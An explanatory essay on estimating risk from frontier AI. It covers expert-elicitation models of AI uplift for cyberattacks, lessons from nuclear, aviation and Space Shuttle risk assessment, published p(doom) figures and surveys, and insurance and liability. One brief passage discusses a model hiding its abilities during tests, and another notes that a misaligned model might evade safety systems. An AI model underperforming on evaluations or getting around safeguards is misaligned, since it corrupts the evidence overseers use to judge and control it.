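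**Baseline.** Analysts then estimate every factor for a world in which attackers have little or no help from AI, using records of past attacks, incident reports and the judgement of specialists. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a small test of expert review. The researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for those three, before sending the full set to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and deliberately planted errors.

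Analysts need measurable indicators to connect a particular AI model to the calculation. SaferAI mostly uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks on which anyone can score a model. The cyber study uses Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. When the researchers chose these benchmarks, models could still score higher on both, and the tasks in each can be ranked by difficulty. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, although phishing depends on it.

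**Expert elicitation.** No data show how a benchmark score changes the number of successful attacks, so SaferAI asks specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured way of obtaining probability estimates from specialists where data are scarce. Each expert imagines that a certain task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, then estimates a factor for attackers who have that model. The expert gives four numbers:

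- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- a best guess
- the probability that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

In a variant of the Delphi method, the experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group and answer again, changing their answers if they wish. This exposes misunderstandings without forcing anyone to agree. SaferAI also brings in forecasters with strong records to question the experts' reasoning.

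**Aggregation.** Finally, analysts turn each expert's answers into a curve of possible values. For quantities such as the number of groups, SaferAI uses a curve whose average is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where *a* and *b* are its lowest and highest points and *m* is the most likely value. For example, if the number of groups is most likely 300 but could be anything from 200 to 1,000, the average is 400. The analysts link the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which probabilities depend on which events, and run a Monte Carlo simulation through it. Each run takes all its values from a single expert, so that a pessimist's answers stay together. The result is a full range of losses, from which a regulator could read off the chance of exceeding any particular sum.

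### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. The experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock the victim's files and demand money. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, making 50 sets of estimates, and then revise them. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

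For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by asking the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five people with invented professional backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of autumn 2025 raised the expected harm above the baseline. Expected harm rose most for phishing by amateurs, because models were already good at collecting information about people and writing personal messages. The estimates were much higher still for a model that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. Those estimates are probably a better guide to the models of late 2026. The main reason for the increase varied by scenario. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers or made them more successful, and in others it mainly raised the damage.

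Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead and hinder skilled attackers. But the researchers also found a statistical cause, which is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average. The two results are therefore at least as much evidence about how the simulated experts make estimates as about how AI affects attackers.

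Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared directly. On the chance of completing a step, the simulated experts were within 6 percent of the humans on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, some of their estimates were as much as 70 percent lower. Multiplying such estimates together makes the gap much wider. If three quantities are each 70 percent too low, their product is too low by a factor of about 37. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were much larger than the simulated experts', in some cases more than ten times as large.

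Both groups made odd mistakes. The simulated experts sometimes estimated that a more capable model would have less effect than a weaker one, even though, according to the question, it could do everything the weaker one could. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Some human experts appropriately widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group, but others hardly adjusted theirs.

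Nobody knows which group was more accurate, because there is no record of attacks to check their estimates against. If the humans were right, the figures for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and recommend using them only for comparisons, such as which kinds of attack to worry about first.

Their models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI model and that defenders do nothing new in response. The results therefore describe the danger before safeguards, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the risk that remains after them. The method could include safeguards as one more factor, though someone would also have to estimate how much of the uplift they prevent. In the worked example, safeguards that prevented three quarters of the uplift would reduce the expected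 harm from $288 million to $117 million.

### Asking for the total instead

A simpler approach is to describe a danger and ask experts directly for its probability. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this with 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average answer was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks.

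Those 18 risks are not independent. "Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", for instance, can describe the same event. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85 percent or more, but nobody can work out the actual total because the answers do not show how much the risks overlap. The definition of a catastrophe also covers both a loss of $100 billion and the far worse loss of a million lives, so two experts who both answered 10 percent may have had quite different disasters in mind. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10 percent.

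Asking experts directly about total losses does have one advantage over SaferAI's approach, because they can allow for effects that the analyst's formula leaves out, such as criminals rushing into a profitable line of attack or companies improving their defences after heavy losses. And if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, using the formula may hide their disagreement.

SaferAI's experts found narrow questions easier to answer, though, and it is easier to ensure that everyone is answering the same question. An estimate of total harm also doesn't show a developer which safeguard would help most. It would make sense to use both methods. If the detailed calculation gives $300 million and the same experts estimate $3 billion when asked directly for the total, either the formula has left something out or the experts are picturing a different danger. SaferAI has not yet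 made this comparison, mainly because experts' time is expensive.

### Wide bands, biology and dark speculation

Analysts can also give up precision to cover more dangers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from methods engineers use for reactors and spacecraft. They take an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools one at a time, ask what harm each could lead to, and place the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands. Each band covers one or more orders of magnitude, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. They argue that an assessment's usefulness often depends more on asking the right question than on how well it is answered.

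Using bands loses little precision when the detailed estimate is so uncertain. In the worked example, 90 percent of the results fell within an elevenfold range, so a band from $100 million to $1 billion would be nearly as informative. The drawback is that better safeguards could halve a risk and leave it in the same band, while a trivial change could push another risk across a boundary.

For biological weapons, the calculation can start with an uplift study. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites an estimate by the researcher Luca Righetti (2025) of what the results of such studies would imply. He assumed, for example, that AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and estimated how much more likely that would make an epidemic started by a lone attacker. This approach is useful because researchers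 know beforehand which results would be alarming. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear gain on its core tasks from the models of mid-2025, so the best guess for the increase from those models would be about zero, give or take several percentage points. How much a gain in skill raises the risk of an epidemic depends on how many people would want to start one, which no laboratory trial can measure.

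All these methods need somebody to have thought of the danger first. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have already happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based on history covers only the first group. The paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The writers would then start again, so that each round added to the dangers somebody had considered. Insurers already do some of this work under the American government's terrorism insurance programme, which requires them to estimate their losses from invented attacks unlike any that have happened.

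In the simplest version of their mathematics, the losses up to time *t* are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen on average once in 50 years and cost $10 billion each, the expected loss is $200 million a year. A danger that nobody has imagined is missing from both the count and the average cost, so an estimate without it will be too low if everything else is right.

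Carpenter and colleagues also expect detailed scenarios to calm exaggerated fears, because an implausible story becomes harder to believe once someone has to spell out each step. This is possible, but psychologists have found that extra detail can make a story seem more likely, even though every added condition makes it less likely. Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend, should help, especially if the underwriters estimate each step separately. Even after many rounds of speculation, no one would know how many dangers remain unimagined.

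### Reactors, aircraft and the Space Shuttle

SaferAI takes inspiration from nuclear power, where engineers began with rough numbers and improved them over decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with a single failure, such as a broken pipe, and traces what happens if each safety system works or fails.

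A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The commission withdrew its support for part of the study in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, while the study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the danger. The accident suggests that the study's ranking of dangers was more reliable than its probabilities, though a single accident can't prove that the ranking was correct.

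Aviation regulators go further and set a limit on the calculated risk. A failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. No manufacturer could test for that long, so engineers combine the failure rates of parts that they can test. If three independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But a single event can disable all three, as happened in 1989 when debris from a burst engine hit a United Airlines DC-10's hydraulic systems.

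*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators set the risk limit in aviation, while AI developers in effect set their own when they choose their safeguards. The paper proposes that regulators set a limit for AI through a democratic process. For example, they might allow at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Analysts would then work out which test scores call for which level of protection to keep the risk below that limit.

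People can reach very different estimates of the risk from the same machine, as they did with the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers at NASA, the American space agency, put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

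Engineers in these fields had three advantages that analysts of frontier AI mostly lack:

- **Failure data.** Pumps, valves and engines fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Most harm from AI is either too new or too rare, and attackers do not publish their failed attempts.
- **Stable designs.** An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, so evidence about it builds up. Frontier models change within months.
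- **Parts that do not adapt.** A valve does not look for a way around a safety system. Attackers do, and a misaligned model might as well. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task of assessing a modern AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

Engineers can divide a reactor into components with known failure rates, but nobody can yet do this with the inside of a language model. SaferAI instead divides an attack into stages. This works best for attacks whose stages are familiar, such as ransomware, and less well for a model that acts against its developer's intentions in unforeseen ways. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no agreement on which current methods are best, although the European Union's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" ones.

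### Can an explicit number be corrected?

SaferAI's main defence of its estimates is that others can correct them. If analysts predict that AI will multiply losses from some attack by ten and the losses don't change, they know their risk model is wrong somewhere. A grade of "low" contains no such prediction. The strength of this defence depends on what is wrong with an estimate.

The most obvious weakness is a lack of data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored the limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI. Sparse data should widen the range of an estimate, but it isn't a reason to prefer words to numbers, because someone who chooses "low" has no more data than someone who writes "1 in 1,000". A numerical estimate is also fairly easy to correct. A critic with better evidence could argue that the success rate in the worked example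 should be 3 percent instead of 4, and anyone could see that the expected harm falls from $288 million to $216 million.

Intelligent adversaries are harder to model because the inputs affect each other. SaferAI's models do not account for the effect of the success rate on the number of attackers. If the higher success rate in the worked example attracted 450 groups instead of 300, the expected harm would be $432 million. If victims improved their defences in response and cut the success rate to 3 percent, it would be $216 million with the original 300 groups. More careful estimates of each input would not fix this, because the formula leaves out the effect of one input on another. Writing the formula down does at least let critics identify the omission.

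Ignoring shared errors can make a range too narrow. Experts read the same reports and may overrate or underrate AI together. The simulation in the worked example assumed that the three errors were unrelated. If they always went in the same direction and by the same factor, the 90 percent range would widen from $87–960 million to $36 million–$2.3 billion, and the expected harm would rise from $376 million to about $640 million, even with the same best guesses. If a regulator allowed no more than a 5 percent chance of losses above $1 billion a year, the model would pass with unrelated errors, which put that chance at about 4 percent, but fail with shared errors, which raise it to about 16 percent.

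A model that hides its abilities during tests would create the same kind of shared error, because every benchmark score, and every estimate that depends on one, would be too low. SaferAI's researchers expect that the probability of this would matter more than anything else in their models if they included it.

More precise inputs can't make up for missing scenarios. SaferAI's selection favours attacks that have been common in the past, which its researchers think is reasonable for estimates that look one year ahead. But a rare disaster can add more to the expected harm than all the common attacks combined. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $500 billion adds $500 million, compared with $288 million for the whole worked example. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their questions to experts probably capture extreme losses poorly, and suggest modelling them separately. Without that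 separate modelling, a sum over common scenarios can't show that the total risk is acceptable.

The danger of false precision is that readers will remember "$288 million" and forget the range around it. Analysts can reduce this risk by publishing the range first, or only a band, and stating the assumptions behind it. Verbal grades have the same problem, since they hide a range that may be just as wide.

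SaferAI has not yet checked its estimates against real incidents. It plans to publish predictions before uplift studies report their results. One of its risk models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise, which security companies should be able to observe. It will be hard to tell how much of a rise is due to AI, because both AI models and attackers keep changing. A few years of data could still expose a bad estimate for a frequent crime like ransomware, but not for a catastrophe that might happen once in a thousand years. Critics of an estimate for such a catastrophe would have to challenge its inputs and formula.

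An explicit estimate also gets corrected only if someone wants to correct it. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers put the chance of a shuttle failure at 1 in 100,000, even though a safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that about 1 in 25 had failed. The managers kept their figure until seven astronauts had died and a commission from outside the agency examined it.

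## What do published odds of an AI catastrophe tell us?

SaferAI's models estimate losses from particular kinds of attack, whereas a p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who give one in an interview or a post seldom base it on a calculation. These figures are good evidence of how worried the people who build AI are, but poor evidence of how large the danger is, and they do not give the risk from any particular model.

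### What Amodei and Hubinger said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given several estimates of the risk from AI. In July 2023, when a journalist asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI, he put the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%" (Fortune, 2023). People usually attribute to him a range of 10 to 25 percent, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as applying to the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a Washington summit on September 17, 2025, he said that he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025).

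None of these remarks, as quoted, gives a time span or mentions extinction. A permanent world dictatorship could also count as going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the 10 to 25 percent as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei was probably also speaking loosely, since the split into 25 and 75 percent leaves no room for a mixed outcome.

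Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models act as people intend, was more specific. In September 2026, within a day of his colleague Jacob Coxon resigning in protest, he wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). He specified an outcome and a period but gave only a lower bound, so someone who believed the chance was 60 percent could have written the same thing.

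Most headlines left out Hubinger's caveat, as State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out. He considered the risk from current models low, citing Anthropic's own risk report, but worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might arise once AI systems build their own successors. His essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". His 10 percent estimate is compatible with Anthropic's grade of "low" because the two refer to different systems.

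Published odds of an AI catastrophe vary widely between people, and even one person may give two different figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said he would advise governments to assume a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. But according to the essay *The Problem*, he said in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to less than 0.01 percent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and notes that people define "doom" differently.

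### What surveys add

A survey can at least put the same question to many people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. This appears to be the latest round of their survey with published results, so the answers predate every model now at the frontier. The main question was how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

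Two forecasting exercises included people who specialise in prediction. In a tournament from late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, spent months trying to persuade each other (Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the same organiser asked a newer panel about large-scale deaths under slow and rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

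| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome | Within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, because people cannot control AI | No limit | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
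| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

The median doesn't show how widely the answers varied. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers to the researchers' main question ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent, three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier version of the paper that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

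The first and third rows of the table can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The survey gave each version of the question to a different, randomly chosen group, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

The format of an answer may matter far more. In one experiment, people read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of human extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts, the group behind the researcher survey, replies in its *FAQ* that this effect has appeared only once. It also doubts that someone who means 0.0001 percent would write 5 percent when they could write 0 or 1. This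 reply is a reasonable defence of the researchers' median, but a weaker defence of surveys of the public.

The odds also depend on who answers. At a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a similar question was in the 40 to 60 percent range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chooses to attend such an event, and partly to changes in the question and two more years of AI progress.

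AI Impacts has good evidence that activists did not produce its result. Only 15 percent of the researchers it contacted took part, but those who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. This reduces the concern about bias, but it is less reassuring about the respondents' expertise, since people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as the full group.

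An estimate can also seem to confirm published figures when it is derived from them. Kauk put the researchers' main question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' answers varied much less than the researchers' did, but 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. A person who asks a chatbot for its p(doom) may only be getting an average of published estimates.

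### From a belief about civilisation to the risk of one release

Hubinger's figure is a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, a degree of belief. We have no record of other civilisations building superintelligence, so we cannot check the figure against an observed survival rate. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute it either, because Hubinger allowed for an almost 90 percent chance of survival.

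A p(doom) also includes guesses about how quickly AI will improve, whether research on controlling it will succeed and how governments will respond. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give different figures because one expects Congress to respond better than the other does.

To assess a release, a developer needs to know how much the release changes the probability of a catastrophe:

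added risk = P(catastrophe if released) − P(catastrophe if not released)

A p(doom) is an average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance *r* that the release happens:

p(doom) = r × P(catastrophe if released) + (1 − r) × P(catastrophe if not released)

Suppose the probability of release, *r*, is one half and p(doom) is 10 percent. The probability of catastrophe could be 10 percent with or without the release, in which case the release makes no difference. It could be 12 percent with the release and 8 percent without it, so the release adds 4 percentage points. Or it could be 8 percent with the release and 12 percent without it, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise take the customers. All three cases give the same p(doom). Choosing between them requires assumptions about what rivals would do, who would get access, which safeguards would hold and whether the release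 would speed up the next generation of models.

The risk from any one model depends on how the total is divided among releases. If developers release 100 frontier models in a decade and each carries the same independent risk, a total of 10 percent implies about 0.1 percent per model. But Hubinger expects the danger to come from later systems. If the first 90 models each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, the last ten would need to carry about 1 percent each to reach the same total. The next release would then carry about a hundredth of the risk it would have under an equal split.

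### The case against using these numbers in policy

Many risk management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require action, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use published odds of an AI catastrophe at all. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that nobody can justify these particular numbers.

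A forecaster could estimate the risk from past cases, as a car insurer does from the records of similar drivers. Insurers disagree about which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither provides much evidence about whether people can control a superintelligence. Deaths that AI has already caused would not help either. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in such deaths would probably imply a very low risk, but only from current technology.

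Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. No one has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. They can then use physics and some data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be for its dust to darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. There is no such law connecting small AI accidents to large ones, and the outcome depends on what people decide to do.

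Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't reveal whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a forecast below 1 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between a forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 1 percent minimum changes only one forecast in a hundred and worsens the expected score on those forecasts by only about 0.00003. By their calculation, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is less accurate than one who reports the true probabilities.

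This proves less than it seems to, because the trillion comes from a test in which the two forecasters answer different questions, few of them about rare events. A test made up only of rare events would be far shorter. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1 percent chance of happening, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that none of them happened. Such a test could therefore, in principle, detect a forecaster who exaggerates the chances of rare events. But a good record on floods and bank failures would not show that the same person could judge superintelligence, so the main difficulty is still the lack of comparable cases.

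Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) signals commitment in some circles. They say there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but set those aside because high estimates are the ones people use to justify restrictions.

People can also interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that 10 percent can be shorthand for deep uncertainty inside a laboratory, while an airline passenger given the same odds of a crash would leave the plane. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Gold objects to Hubinger's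 figure because a percentage from the head of alignment science sounds like an expert's estimate based on evidence. Gold thinks Hubinger could have warned people without giving a number.

### Why decisions still need an estimate

AI Impacts replies that policy already relies on guesses about the future. A government that lets developers proceed is acting as if the danger were small enough, even if nobody states a figure. Without a figure, that guess is harder to challenge, which is also a weakness of verbal risk grades and of Gold's alternative, a warning without a number. AI Impacts concedes that its survey is unreliable as a forecast, but argues that the answers still show that some people who work on AI are worried, and that the exact numbers need more careful analysis before anyone acts on them.

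Even a low figure may justify precaution. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that it would be enough to have a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that people could not be confident of surviving. How much precaution a low figure supports depends on the cost. Suppose a measure would cut the probability of catastrophe, *p*, by a tenth, and value the loss at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output and surely too little for extinction. A measure that costs $10 billion is worthwhile if

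p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion

which is true if *p* is above 0.1 percent. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent from 2022 both pass, so a government that trusted either group could go ahead without deciding which was right. (LeCun's figure would fail.) If the measure cost $1 trillion, *p* would have to be above 10 percent, and the decision would depend entirely on whom the government believed.

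Valuing extinction as an infinite loss would not show which measures to take, because any measure with the slightest chance of helping would be justified however much it cost, including measures that conflict with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

The cut of a tenth is also a guess, and it matters as much as *p*. One reader pointed out in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that policymakers need to know what an intervention would change. For asteroids the starting point is clear, because the asteroid will arrive whatever people do. AI has no obvious equivalent, since companies already try to make their products controllable in order to sell them. Saeri and colleagues at least told the experts in their Delphi study to assume that everyone carried on as before.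 Amodei and Hubinger, in the remarks quoted here, did not say what they were assuming.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a p(doom) cannot justify an expensive restriction by itself, and it is even less useful for deciding whether to approve a particular model. But their advice to reject limits on AI development does not follow. Another reader objected that estimates too unreliable to support restrictions are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but people who would bear the risk without having agreed to it could ask to put the burden on those who oppose limits.

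The 2026 panel also forecast some events that people can check within a few years. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. The experts' accuracy on such questions would show whether they could predict how faster AI progress turns into harm, but it would not prove them right about extinction.

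## Can insurance, liability or the stock market put a price on the danger?

Insurers and investors lose money when they misjudge a danger, so the prices they set could be better evidence than a p(doom) published by someone who loses nothing if it turns out to be wrong. These prices reflect part of the danger from frontier AI, mostly everyday mistakes and losses that a developer would have to pay for itself. They leave out most of the cost of a catastrophe, because it could exceed what any insurer or developer could pay.

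### How an insurer sets a premium

An insurer begins with the expected loss, then adds its running costs and a charge for uncertainty. Much of that charge pays for capital, the money that an insurer keeps in reserve for a bad year and on which its owners expect a return:

premium = expected loss + running costs + capital × required return

Suppose 10,000 businesses each buy $1 million of cover against their chatbots' mistakes, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of a full claim in any year. The expected loss is $10,000 per customer. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will rarely see more than 130, so it needs only about $30 million in reserve beyond the expected claims. If its owners want an 8 percent return on that reserve, each customer must pay another $240, which brings the premium to $10,240 before running costs.

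But if all the businesses use the same AI model, a single fault could hit them all at once. Suppose the chance of that is 1 in 100 a year and there are no other claims. The expected loss is still $10,000 per customer, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $10 billion. Keeping that much money available raises the premium to about $83,000.

Unclear odds raise the premium further. When the economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues surveyed underwriters in the early 1990s, the underwriters wanted markedly higher premiums if experts disagreed about the probability of a loss, even when the average estimate was the same.

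A danger is easiest to insure when many customers face it independently, insurers can estimate from past claims how often it happens, and the largest possible loss is limited. It also helps if customers can't hide how exposed they are. Bad advice from a company's chatbot meets these conditions fairly well. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. An insurer could cover thousands of such claims.

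A catastrophe involving a frontier model meets almost none of the conditions for insurance. There are no past claims, a few models serve a large share of customers, and the developer knows far more about its model than an insurer does. The loss could also be too large for the whole industry to cover. The insurance broker Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, at a little over $700 billion in 2025.

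### What insurers have done about AI

Many older business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover its mistakes even though the insurer never charged for that risk. Some insurers began to exclude AI in 2025. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, covering claims that arise from a customer's use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet.

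Other insurers sell cover for AI separately. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It can pay out if a customer loses money because its chatbot's accuracy has fallen from 95 to 85 percent. Such policies give a company a reason to test its AI before buying cover. But they pay tens of millions of dollars at most, and they insure businesses that use AI against fairly ordinary failures.

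Developers themselves have found less cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03 percent of a $1 trillion loss. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses with no upper limit, so to that extent it is acting as an insurer itself.

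The lack of insurance is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. An insurer would refuse to cover a $1 trillion loss whether its chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, because it could not pay the claim.

### Why liability covers only part of the harm

Liability law can make a company pay for harm that it causes, and so give it a reason to be careful. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer's models carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, and the developer can pay at most $131 billion:

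| | Calculation | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1/1,000 × $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| The developer | 1/1,000 × $131 billion | $131 million |
| Other people | 1/1,000 × $869 billion | $869 million |

Suppose a safeguard would cost $300 million a year and halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would save society $500 million a year but the developer only $65.5 million, so a developer that counted only what it might have to pay would not buy it.

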